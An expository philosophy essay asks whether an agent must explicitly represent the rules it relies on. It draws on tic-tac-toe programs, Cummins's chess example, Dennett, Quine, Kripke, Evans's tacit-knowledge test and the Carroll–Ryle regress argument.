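# Whether an agent must explicitly represent the rules it relies on

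## Relying on, executing, representing and endorsing a rule

An agent, in the broad sense used in computer science and philosophy, is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays a board game. An observer can often describe an agent's behavior with a rule that the agent itself could not state. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though most of them have never come across the rule for ordering adjectives. A chess program moves its knights correctly without storing any claim that its rules are the right ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and logic have asked when such behavior is enough, and when an agent needs a statement of the rule that it can use and inspect.

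Early AI researchers debated a version of this question: whether to store knowledge as procedures or as declarative sentences. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Cummins (1986) recalls that the debate faded once everyone agreed that the choice depends on programming convenience. He reopens it because he thinks its distinction between representing a rule and executing it is worth keeping.

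### Three programs for noughts and crosses

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to complete a line of three wins. One of the rules is that a player may mark only an empty square. The example here is three programs that all obey this rule.

The *fixed program* has a move generator, a routine that scans the nine squares, lists only the unmarked ones and passes the list to the part of the program that picks the move. The program's working memory contains no sentence about empty squares.

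The *rulebook program* contains nothing specific to noughts and crosses. At the start of a game it loads a file of rules, including "play only on empty squares", and it works out its options by applying these rules to the board position. If the referee accepts a move that a stored rule prohibits, a repair routine in the program amends that rule in the file.

The *checking program* has the same rulebook, plus the claim "this rulebook describes the current game" and a number for its confidence in that claim. For a program like this, doubt is just a fall in that number. Suppose the confidence starts at 99%, and the referee then lets the opponent write a cross over a nought. Suppose also that referees mistakenly allow this in one in a thousand games of noughts and crosses, while such a move occurs in one in ten games of other kinds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability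 on new evidence, then reduces the odds from 99:1 to 0.99:1, so the confidence falls to about 50%. A second such move, on the same assumptions, reduces it to about 1%.

Programs close to the rulebook program exist. Genesereth, in *General Game Playing*, describes systems that receive the rules of an arbitrary game only when play begins and have to work out legal and effective moves from that description alone. In his notation the empty-square rule is

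`legal(mark(M,N)) :- cell(M,N,b)`

which reads: marking the square in row M and column N is legal if that square holds *b*, a blank. Strass (2024), in *Game Description Language*, teaches a fuller version, on which the square must be blank and it must also be the player's turn. Genesereth's rule can leave out the turn because in his format only one player acts at each step anyway. The condition still holds, but it has moved out of the rule and into the machinery around the rule.

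Genesereth's file also contains update rules. After a player marks a square, the square holds that player's mark and the turn passes to the other player. These rules give the program a *world model*, which is information in an agent from which the effects of actions can be predicted. A world model is separate from a rule about what is allowed. A program could predict what the board would look like after it wrote over an opponent's mark, yet have no information that the move is illegal. If the fixed program simply takes the first square on its list, it has no world model.

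Genesereth contrasts general players with specialised ones such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. He complains that the programmers of specialised systems did most of the interesting analysis in advance, and that the systems "might as well be tele-operated". That is harsh on Deep Blue, but the same is true of the fixed program, because the programmer was the one who knew the rule about empty squares.

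During an ordinary game, all three programs may have the same *policy*, meaning the same mapping from what the agent has observed to what it does, in which case nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. Their behavior differs when the game changes. Suppose the other player and the referee switch, without notice, to a variant that lets players write over each other's marks. The fixed program still considers only empty squares, which is legal but now bad play. The rulebook program detects that the referee has accepted an overwritten mark, amends its rule and continues.

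Unlike the rulebook program, the checking program can keep the rulebook as a correct description of noughts and crosses and conclude that the current game is something else.

### What the terms mean

An agent *conforms to* a rule if it behaves as the rule requires, whatever causes the behaviour. It *executes* a rule if it has the rule as an instruction or mechanism that produces the behaviour. It *explicitly represents* a rule if it has a state whose content is the rule, which the agent itself can use as a premise and check against evidence. It *endorses* a rule if it represents the rule and accepts, on reflection, that the rule is correct or should be followed.

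Each of these can occur without the next. The table needs a fourth program to show conforming without executing. This program names one of the nine squares at random. If it moves first, the probability that its first three moves are all legal is 7/9 × 5/9, or about 43%, and three moves are enough to win a game.

| Case | Conforms | Executes | Explicitly represents | Endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
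| Random program, in a lucky game | yes | no | no | no |
| Fixed program | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rulebook program | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Checking program, while its confidence is high | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A level in the table doesn't necessarily include the ones below it. A fixed program with a faulty camera executes its rule and still plays on an occupied square, because the camera registered the square as empty. Another program might store the rule and use it to answer questions about the game, but pick its moves with a routine that doesn't use it. Cummins points out that a rule stored in memory isn't executed unless something passes control to it. In the rulebook program, an instruction to consult the file does this, and the program executes that instruction without representing it. People can also endorse a rule without following it, as many drivers do with the speed limit.

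The difference between the rulebook program and the checking program is the smallest of the three. The rulebook program acts on its rule and would amend it on contrary evidence, and one could argue that this is already endorsement in every way that matters. But the program has no state whose content is that the rule is correct. It can change the rule, but it cannot hold the rule fixed while checking whether it applies. Acceptance means something only if the agent could also have withheld it, so adding the sentence "this rulebook is correct" to the file would not help if nothing the program observed could change that sentence or what the program did with it.

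An agent can accept that a rule is correct without accepting that it should be followed. A program could be certain that its rulebook describes the game and still cheat when the referee isn't watching. With people, accepting that a rule should be followed often matters more. For instance, *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* ties accountability to a capacity to "adhere" to norms, and its examples include a driver and the norms of the road.

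*Relying on* a rule or assumption is a different relation from all four. An agent relies on something when its choices are good only if that thing holds. That thing may concern the agent's own moves, the opponent, the referee or the board. All three programs rely on marks staying where the players put them. None of them represents this, so it is a *background assumption*, meaning something that must be true for the agent's way of choosing to work but that the agent does not represent. The checking program has background assumptions that the simpler programs lack. Its arithmetic works only if referees err about once in a thousand games, and the program does not represent whether that figure is right.

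### When a state counts as an explicit representation

The three conditions in the definition of explicit representation come from Cummins, who offers them as necessary for saying that a system knows or believes something.

The state has to exist while the agent is running. A programmer may type the comment "only empty squares!" above the move generator, but a compiler discards comments, so the running program does not contain it. A running program can also construct a representation that appears nowhere in its code.

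The agent itself must be able to use the state as a premise. Cummins considers an awkward case for this condition. Many computers store a program's text on disk while another program, an interpreter, reads and executes it. The machine then represents the instructions, but only for the interpreter. A game-playing program run this way has no access to its own instructions and can infer nothing from them.

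Genesereth gives an example of how a program can benefit from access to the rules of a game. In a game he calls Hodgepodge, the players play two unrelated games, such as chess and Othello, side by side, making one move in each per turn. If one game offers *a* moves at each step and the other *b*, a program that searches the combined game *n* moves ahead must examine (*ab*)<sup>*n*</sup> positions. A program that analyses the rules before play can discover that the two games do not interact and search them separately, which leaves *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> positions. With ten moves in each game and a depth of four, that is 20,000 positions instead of 100 million. The program achieves this reduction by reasoning about the rules as data, which it could not do if it had only a move generator that executes them.

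The last condition is that evidence can lead the agent to revise the state. Cummins applies this condition to systems that learn, and he notes that a system can alter its own if-then rules only if they are in its memory as rules, because it cannot access its instructions. Read strictly, the condition excludes the general game players, at least as Genesereth describes them, because they take the game description as given and his account includes no step at which play could correct it. The rulebook program meets the condition only because it has a repair routine. Whether to call a read-only rulebook "explicitly represented" is partly a matter of words, but the difference between an agent that can only reason from a rule and one that can also find out that the rule is wrong matters for several of the questions below.

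These conditions are either met or not. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) argued that how explicitly a representation encodes information also depends on how much computation a particular agent must do to extract it. Most people recognise the number five at once from the numeral "5", but have to work it out from "the fifth root of 3,125". Almost nobody would see that the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also five, although someone who had memorised the powers of five could recall it. So the same symbols can be explicit for one agent and barely usable for another.

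Whether a description of chess is explicit depends on which information is needed and which agent is using it. One could describe chess by listing every position with its legal moves, and Genesereth puts the number of positions above 10<sup>30</sup>. One could also write three or four pages of rules in his notation. With the list and a quick way to find entries, a program could check any single move by looking it up, but it would have to survey a vast number of entries to extract the general fact that bishops move diagonally. The rules make that fact easy to find, though checking a particular move takes a little more computation. Because competitive games limit the time for each move, a rule that takes an hour to extract would be useless during play.

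Kirsh counts information as explicit only if the agent can extract it in constant time, which seems too strict. Longer sentences take longer to understand, so hardly any English sentence would qualify, even though a plainly worded rulebook is about as explicit as anything gets. *Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps a requirement on the structure of the representation but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. That seems the better way to use Kirsh's point. The three conditions determine whether an agent has a representation of the rule at all, and how useful that representation is depends on how hard the rule is to extract.

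### Five questions in one

Whether an agent must explicitly represent the rules it relies on may depend on what the representation is for. The question does not specify a purpose, and at least five are relevant.

1. *Must an agent represent a rule in order to behave well?* The fixed program suggests not, so long as the rule keeps holding.

2. *Must it represent the rule in order to count as believing it?* Cummins says yes, and he denies that executing a rule amounts to knowing or believing it, even tacitly. Someone who thinks that to have a belief is just to behave in the right pattern will say no. The kinds of information that Cummins thinks a system can carry without any such representation bear on this question and on the one before it.

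3. *Must it represent the rule in order to notice that the rule has failed?* The checking program notices because it has a claim to compare with what the referee allows. The fixed program has no such claim. It might still register that something is wrong from a cruder signal, such as a run of lost games, without any indication of which assumption broke.

4. *Must it represent the rule, or even endorse it, in order to trust a successor?* A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, or a later version of an agent that modifies itself. Noughts and crosses never raises this problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, where it has no need to reason about itself, whereas an agent that is part of its environment does. An agent choosing whether to build a copy of itself has to judge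 its own way of reasoning. In 2021, in the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers and Abram Demski argued over whether Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, stands in the way of trusting another agent's reasoning. They did agree about a chess-playing robot: its program does not state that its rules are the correct ones.

5. *Must the agent represent the rule in order for someone to verify the agent?* *Verification* means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that a design has a stated property under stated conditions. The fixed program is an easy case. Nine squares with three possible contents each give 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 arrangements, and an engineer can run the move generator on every one of them and confirm that it never lists an occupied square. The engineer has to state the rule in order to do this, and the program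 does not. The check also covers only the generator: it leaves open whether the camera reads the board correctly and whether the people at the table are playing noughts and crosses.

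## How a program can act on a rule it does not represent

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can attack it with less valuable pieces and gain a move each time it retreats. Dennett found the remark useful for prediction, since an opponent could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program, at any level of representation, meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

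Cummins begins *Inexplicit Information* with this story. He names the program CHESS and first sets aside the possibility that it explicitly represents the goal while it runs. CHESS might have a rule for constructing, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, when that piece is the queen, CHESS will construct the goal "deploy the queen" even though its source code contains no such goal. That would be an ordinary explicit representation, though a reader of the code could easily miss it. So Cummins assumes that CHESS never constructs such a goal, and asks whether information about deploying the queen could still be in the system and help explain its play. He uses the term *inexplicit information* for information that a system carries without any internal symbol that has that content. Such information can be false,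 and in this case it amounts to bad advice.

### Three ways to bring out a queen

The order of a program's steps can carry information. Cummins imagines a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If it has reached the capacitors, the power supply must have passed, even if the program's memory contains no record of this. Programmers rely on such facts all the time. Cummins calls this information *control-implicit* because it depends on where control is in the program, meaning which instruction the machine is executing.

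Early queen moves could arise in this way even in a program whose author was trying to prevent them. Suppose CHESS considers its pieces in order from least to most valuable, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move with the others. The author expects this to prevent early queen moves. But the author wrote the scoring routine mainly for the middle game and endgame, and it gives aggressive moves high scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move must score at least 6 to be acceptable. In the middle game some knight move usually scores 7 or 8, and CHESS plays it without considering the queen. On the fourth move there is little to attack yet, so no pawn, knight, bishop or rook move scores above 4, and CHESS turns to the queen. It has in effect assumed that its other pieces have nothing worthwhile to do. Cummins says only that this comes close to Dennett's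 description. CHESS selects a queen move early in the game because no other move is acceptable, but it has no general policy of deploying the queen early.

Cummins calls information *domain-implicit* when it lies partly in the surroundings. His example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could deduce it from them, even knowing the starting point, without following them on the streets or on a detailed map. Given a second set of directions to Paul's house, a reader could not tell whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place. Still, a visitor who followed the directions and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that they were wrong. The directions do specify a location, but only in combination with the street plan and where the neighbour parks.

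In the case of CHESS, the opponents correspond to the streets. Suppose its tactics aim at early control of the centre and have nothing to do with the queen. Good opponents can frustrate these tactics, and the best can steer the game to a point where only the queen can protect CHESS's knights. CHESS then brings its queen out in game after game, but if anyone has the goal of getting it out, it is the opponent. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say of this version that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", though he still counts the flaw as a flaw in the program.

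Finally, the programmer might simply have written an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. CHESS executes this instruction without representing it. Cummins compares CHESS to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. CHESS does represent other things, such as the board. It also has an instruction to update the current position whenever the opponent has moved, and executing that instruction produces a stored description of the board from which CHESS can reason. CHESS has representations only because it executes instructions like this one, but it does not represent the instructions themselves.

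Only the version with the queen instruction executes the rule "deploy the queen early". The others roughly conform to it while executing different rules. Someone who watched a few games against strong opponents could not tell the versions apart, but they would behave differently under other conditions. Against a beginner who leaves the centre alone, the version with the central tactics leaves its queen on its starting square. If the programmer lowers the acceptable score to 3 for the first ten moves, the version that works through its pieces in order starts to play its knights and bishops. The version with the queen instruction keeps bringing out its queen until someone deletes that instruction.

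### Rule R and belief B

Programs that imitate a human expert often consist of *productions*, which are rules of the form "if condition C holds, do A". Cummins imagines one called FIXIT, which diagnoses faults in household appliances and has the production

**R:** If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in.

Most people who want to start an appliance have no such rule. They have a belief:

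**B:** If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

A system with B has to combine its goal of starting the appliance with the information that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infer that it should check the plug. A system with R just checks the plug. Cummins therefore expects the system with R to be faster and the two systems to make different errors. He doesn't list the errors, but the system with R might, for example, look for the plug on a battery-powered radio. It would also check the same plug forever unless, as Cummins notes, the programmer added a condition that it had not already checked. The system with B might fail to retrieve B at the right moment, or retrieve it and draw no conclusion. But a system with B and the ability to plan could also use B to keep an appliance from starting, by unplugging it, and R doesn't help with that.

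In the old AI controversy over procedures and declarative sentences, the accepted view was that R and B are the same knowledge in different forms. Cummins rejects this view. He argues that a system with R knows what to do, while a system with B has to figure it out, so they differ in what they know. He seems right, because B is a claim about appliances that would be true even if nobody ever repaired one, whereas R is a directive, and directives are neither true nor false.

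The difference in content between R and B does not determine how FIXIT holds R. Cummins is willing to say that FIXIT knows R if it stores R in memory and consults it, but not if R is an instruction in its program. He concludes that a system can have the skill of an appliance fixer or a chess player without knowing what fixers and players typically know. This sounds odd when applied to people, because a repairer who checks plugs without thinking can usually still explain why. She can do so because she has kept B as well, although she no longer needs it for this job.

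### Is executing a rule a way of knowing it?

A common reply to Cummins is that CHESS has *procedural knowledge* of the queen rule because it executes an instruction with that content, just as people know how to swim without being able to describe the strokes. Cummins accepts that ordinary English allows "know how" for people and clever programs, but points out that nobody says a rubber band knows how to stretch. He holds that a system's know-how never amounts to knowledge of the rules it executes, because the system can't reason from those rules or check them against evidence.

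Part of this dispute is about the word "know", but the philosopher Gareth Evans had a better reason for separating beliefs from mere dispositions. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains it with the example of a rat that fell ill after eating some poisonous food and now avoids it. An observer might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only ever keeps the rat away from the food. A person who believes the same thing can avoid the food, keep it from her family, or take small daily doses in the hope of becoming immune, depending on what else she believes and wants. In Evans's phrase, her belief is "at the service of" indefinitely many projects.

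A chess player who believes in moving the queen early can teach this to pupils, watch for it from an opponent, or avoid it when playing a child, whereas the instruction in CHESS has exactly one use. John Campbell objected that some real knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also serves few projects. Wright answers that someone who knows the plot can state it, lie about it, keep silent or deny it sarcastically, depending on her aims. This answers Campbell's example, but a rule can still have more or fewer uses. A program might use one both to choose moves and to annotate other people's games, and Evans's argument sets no number of uses at which a disposition becomes a belief.

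Dennett thinks this is the wrong place to look for belief. In his view, an observer finds out what a system believes by taking the "intentional stance", which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. His examples include thermostats, clams, and a chess computer that won't take a knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook.

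On this view an observer does not need to look inside CHESS. To the objection that all three versions would then have the same belief about queens, Dennett can reply that this holds only for an observer who has seen them under a narrow range of conditions. If the opponents or the scoring changed, attributing the same belief to all three would start to fail. Dennett and Cummins therefore disagree less about these cases than they seem to, because the facts Cummins finds in the code eventually lead to different predictions. They still disagree over whether "belief" is a good word for the version with the instruction.

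Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982) also classifies inner workings, and Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) sets out the scheme. A system represents information *explicitly* if it contains a physical structure with that meaning, placed where the system can use it, and a mechanism for reading it. It represents *implicitly* whatever its explicit information logically implies. A program that stores "bishops move diagonally" and "this piece is a bishop" implicitly represents that this piece moves diagonally. A system represents information *tacitly* if the information is neither stored nor implied by what is stored but still helps to explain the system's behavior, as when a pocket calculator conforms to the rules of arithmetic without reading a statement of them. In this sense, the queen instruction is tacit, and so, confusingly, is most of what Cummins calls control-implicit.

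Chandler complains that Dennett never properly defined "tacit", and offers a definition based on biological function. On this definition, an organism tacitly believes that certain circumstances hold if it has a trait that does its job only in those circumstances, and no other trait that switches the first one on only when they hold. This excludes the planets, which fit Kepler's laws but whose motion has no function. But it counts the background assumptions of anything that does have a function as beliefs. For example, the noughts-and-crosses program with a built-in move generator would tacitly believe that marks stay where players put them, although nothing it observed could make it doubt this.

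Chandler then classes the early queen as a tacit *desire*, arguing that the designer built CHESS to bring its queen out. That is true only of the version with the instruction. When the early queen results from the order in which CHESS considers its pieces, it is a side effect that the designer was trying to avoid. By Chandler's own standard, it has no function in that case, so it should not count as a desire.

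Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head, took the strictest position. As Chandler reports it, Fodor's view was that every belief or desire that explains behavior is a relation to an internal representation. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, people may loosely attribute beliefs that are not represented, just as they call many impure liquids water, but only the represented beliefs explain behavior, as only the H<sub>2</sub>O quenches thirst.

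As Fodor understood the slogan, CHESS must represent whatever an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires cites as a cause, such as the belief that the rook is in danger. The rules that take the system from that belief to a move can be built into it without being represented. Requiring CHESS to represent every rule it runs on would start a regress, because the machinery that reads a represented rule also runs on rules. Chandler reports that Fodor treated the queen case as procedural knowledge, the description that Cummins rejects.

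### Fitting, guiding and something in between

If a program has readable source code, anyone can find out which rules it executes by reading the code. People and animals have no source code, and several rules may predict their behavior equally well. What would make it true that an English speaker, for example, executes one of these rules and not another?

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, explains the difficulty with a story about Danish schoolboys. In the story, boys at one school learn English from a grammar in the old Latin style, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning that exactly the same strings of words are grammatical sentences under both, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both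 describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because for Quine a rule guides behavior only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding any of them.

Fitting is what this discussion has called conforming. Guiding is at least as demanding as explicit representation, and executing lies somewhere between fitting and guiding. In Quine's day, Noam Chomsky and his followers were claiming that native speakers have one particular system of rules implicitly in mind, even though they can't state it. This claim also falls between fitting and guiding. Quine didn't dismiss it, but he wanted to know what could count as evidence for it. Suppose two grammars agree on which strings are sentences, but one divides the sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and the other into *A* and *BC*. Speakers' judgements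 about which strings are sentences can't decide between these grammars. Asking speakers which division is the real one doesn't help either, because the linguist has no test for what "real" means here. Quine suggested looking at speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence, or which inferences from it, they will accept.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that speakers often recognise a well-formulated rule of grammar "from the inside", much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise a repressed belief. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers would recognise most of the rules linguists propose, because those rules are too abstract and technical. Waights Hickman defends the stronger claim that speakers' competence consists in rationally accessible knowledge of facts and principles about meaning.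 If that is correct, speakers of a language are a poor example of agents that execute rules without representing them, though the example of CHESS would be unaffected.

In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, published a puzzle about rules that agree on every case so far and disagree later. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, supposes that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant not *plus* but *quus*:

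x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

In that case she should answer 5, and nothing in her past answers shows otherwise.

The natural reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections to this kind of reply. First, people's dispositions are finite, so nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, but "plus" applies to those numbers too. Second, people make systematic errors, and someone who always forgets to carry still means plus but adds incorrectly. Third, meaning plus has to determine what she ought to answer, and a disposition determines only what she would answer.

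The puzzle can be partly solved for a machine. A quus routine, unlike a plus routine, has to compare its inputs with 57, so an engineer can look for that comparison to find out which rule the machine executes, at least for numbers it can handle. But if the machine outputs 5 for 68 + 57 because of an odd connection in its wiring, the wiring alone can't determine whether it is a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Kripke's objection about what someone ought to answer therefore still holds against anyone who looks only at the mechanism. The designer's intention settles this for a pocket calculator, and for an animal one might appeal to biological function, as Chandler does.

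### A test by causal structure

Quine had asked for evidence that could distinguish between rules with the same output. In 1981, Evans proposed some, using a small language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

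Wright compares two theories of what the sentences mean. The *list theory* has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. The *word theory* has twenty-one: ten specify what each name refers to, ten specify the condition for each predicate to apply, and one states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the thing named. The theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so speakers who had mastered the whole language would talk the same way whichever theory was true of them.

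Evans read each theory as a claim about what causes a speaker's understanding. On the list theory, a speaker has a hundred separate internal states, each of which explains her reaction to one sentence. On the word theory, she has twenty. Each sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps to explain her reactions to ten sentences. The theories therefore make different predictions about how she learns the language and how she might lose it.

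| What happens | List theory | Word theory |
|---|---|---|
| She has learned ten sentences that between them contain every word | She still has to learn the other ninety | She can understand the other ninety |
| One internal state fails | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences that share a word |
| The states for *a* and *F* both fail | There are no such states | She loses nineteen sentences (ten with *a* and ten with *F*, less the one they share) |

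The evidence could be very strong. Suppose a speaker loses exactly ten sentences after an injury, and all ten contain *a*. If the injury had destroyed ten of the hundred states at random, the chance that all ten lost sentences would share a word is about one in 870 billion. An observer could gather this evidence without examining the speaker's brain, though Evans thought that a full account of the brain would be decisive. Wright argues instead that patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the brain people accepted. He also remarks that the philosophers who build theories of meaning for real languages have generally used no data on learning or loss.

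The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a case from Martin Davies that defeats the simple version of the test. A speaker has the list theory in her head, with its hundred results stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, which can be pictured as flowing along the rows and down the columns. If the flow to the row for *a* stops, she loses all ten sentences containing *a*, exactly as the word theory predicts. But no state of hers carries the information that *a* names John. The nutrient supply happens to follow the layout of the grid, and would do so whatever the cells contained.

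Davies added a test of revision to exclude such cases. If speakers start using *a* as a name for Harry, someone with a single state for *a* can change that state, and her understanding of all ten sentences changes with it, but the speaker with the nutrient-fed grid has to correct ten cells.

How speakers revise their understanding can also distinguish the word theory from a close rival, which has no separate axiom for combining names with predicates and instead builds the combination into each predicate's axiom. Suppose speakers began to use every sentence of the language to deny what it used to assert. A speaker with a separate combining rule could understand all hundred sentences in the new way by revising that one rule, while a speaker who fitted the rival theory would have to revise ten predicates. Evans credits speakers with twenty states, which is awkward for him because the rival has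 twenty axioms and the word theory has twenty-one. Wright noticed the mismatch and traced it to how Evans defines the states for names and predicates. Anyone who has those states can already combine the words, so the combining axiom adds nothing.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises a doubt about Davies's repair as well: a cleverer mechanism might imitate the pattern of revision too. It could, for example, copy any change in one cell along the whole row. But if it reliably carried the right changes to exactly the sentences sharing a word, it would function as a state for that word, and it is hard to see what more the word theory could require. The post also objects that none of this involves the speaker's reasons or concepts, so that "it isn't any form of knowledge". Evans would have accepted much of that. He used the phrase "tacit knowledge", but held that the states in question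 are isolated from the rest of a person's beliefs.

Wright objects that the evidence doesn't favour the word theory over the list theory. One could keep the list theory and add a purely causal claim, for instance that a single brain state contributes to understanding every sentence containing *a*. This is a good reason to hesitate before saying that the speaker knows what *a* means by way of an axiom. It is a weaker objection to the claim that she executes one rule for all those sentences, because the added causal claim already includes a shared mechanism.

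He also points out that a theorist could write a program that finds its way home as pigeons do, and later discover how a pigeon's brain carries out such a program, without finding a separate part of the brain for each rule. Similarly, to save time, a compiler may copy a short routine into every place that uses it. Damage to one copy then leaves the others working, so the program breaks down as if it contained a list of separate cases, although the programmer wrote a single rule. The absence of a shared pattern of breakdown and revision is therefore weak evidence against a shared rule, though the presence of such a pattern is good evidence for one.

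A programmer can run the same kind of test on CHESS. In the version with the queen instruction, deleting one line stops the early queen moves and leaves the rest of its play mostly unchanged. The version that works through its pieces in order has no such line. Lowering its acceptable score stops the early queen moves, but also changes which pawn, knight and bishop moves CHESS will accept, because the same score applies to them all. A trained network has no lines to delete, so researchers have to look for the relevant states first, often with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a given fact from the network's internal activations.

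## Why not every rule can be represented

A programmer may be able to make a program represent any particular rule it relies on, but not all of them at once, for a reason philosophers have known for more than a century. CHESS, for example, brought its queen out early because of rules that it executed without representing. Its programmer might move those rules into a file that the program consults, as the rulebook program does with "play only on empty squares".

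### The regress, premise by premise

The argument starts from an assumption that it goes on to refute.

1. An agent can follow a rule only by consulting a representation of it.
2. Consulting a representation and applying it is something an agent can do correctly or incorrectly, so there is a rule for doing it.
3. By the first assumption, the agent has to consult a representation of that rule too, before it can apply the original one.
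4. The same holds for this new consultation, and for every one after it.
5. No agent can complete an endless series of consultations before it acts.

An agent must execute some rules without looking them up. Otherwise, nobody would ever follow a rule, and people and programs plainly do.

The rulebook program's file contains the rule that a square may be marked if it is blank, and its memory records that the square in row 1, column 3 is blank. To conclude that it may mark that square, the program has to substitute 1 and 3 into the rule, match the rule's condition against the record, and add the conclusion. The programmer could write this procedure into the file as another rule: "If a rule's condition matches a recorded fact, add the rule's conclusion." But something would still have to apply that new rule.

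Rejecting the second premise, on the grounds that an agent can apply a rule without a further rule, grants the conclusion, since the agent is then doing something without consulting anything. Nor would the regress end if the file included the line "apply every rule in this file, including this one". That line would cover all the consultations, but the agent would have to consult it endlessly, because the regress is one of repeated acts and can involve only a few different rules.

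### Carroll's tortoise

The best-known version of the argument is a comic dialogue by the author of the Alice books, Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise takes two steps and a conclusion from the first proof in Euclid's geometry, which constructs a triangle with three equal sides:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
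(Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who are not yet obliged to accept Z. The first grants that Z follows from A and B but doesn't accept A and B. The second accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and force it by logic to accept Z.

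Achilles asks it to accept the point it has withheld:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C in his notebook. He does, and tells it that it must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise observes that this is another "if" statement, which it might fail to see. So Achilles asks it to grant one more:

(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

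The Tortoise grants D and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles warns that "Logic would take you by the throat", but the Tortoise replies that whatever Logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles writes down E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise grants every premise that Achilles asks it to accept but draws no conclusion from them. Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write C, the rule that the conclusion must be true if the first two premises are, in his notebook as one more premise. A person reasons from premises, and adding another premise doesn't draw the conclusion for them.

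Writing C down can still be useful. Suppose a program stores A, B and C in a file and has a routine that looks for an "if" sentence whose conditions are all in the file, then adds its conclusion. The program reaches Z in one step. Without C, the routine would have no "if" sentence to apply. Adding D makes no difference, because the program already reaches Z with the routine and couldn't use D without it.

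Nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to it, though it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic. According to Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, later drew the lesson that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that a human activity "can never be summed up in a set of explicit precepts". The first half of this lesson seems right. The second half goes further than the dialogue, in which Achilles's notebook can't take the step from A and B to Z but doesn't leave out any fact about that step.

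### Ryle, Quine and Wittgenstein

Gilbert Ryle used the regress to argue against what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first thinking of the right instruction and then carrying it out. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he objected that thinking of an instruction is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player can recall a sound maxim when it doesn't apply. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of thinking before it, nobody could begin. Ryle gives the example of a boy who has learned chess by watching. He can't state the rules, but he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one.

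Quine used the regress in *Truth by Convention* (1936). Some philosophers held that people make the truths of logic true by adopting conventions. There are infinitely many such truths, so nobody could have adopted a convention for each one. The conventions would have to be general, such as "every statement of this form is true". But to apply a general convention to a particular statement, a person has to reason that the statement has this form and is therefore true, which already requires logic. Quine considered the reply that people might adopt conventions through their behavior and state them only later. He found this plausible as a description, but doubted that calling such behavior a convention explained anything.

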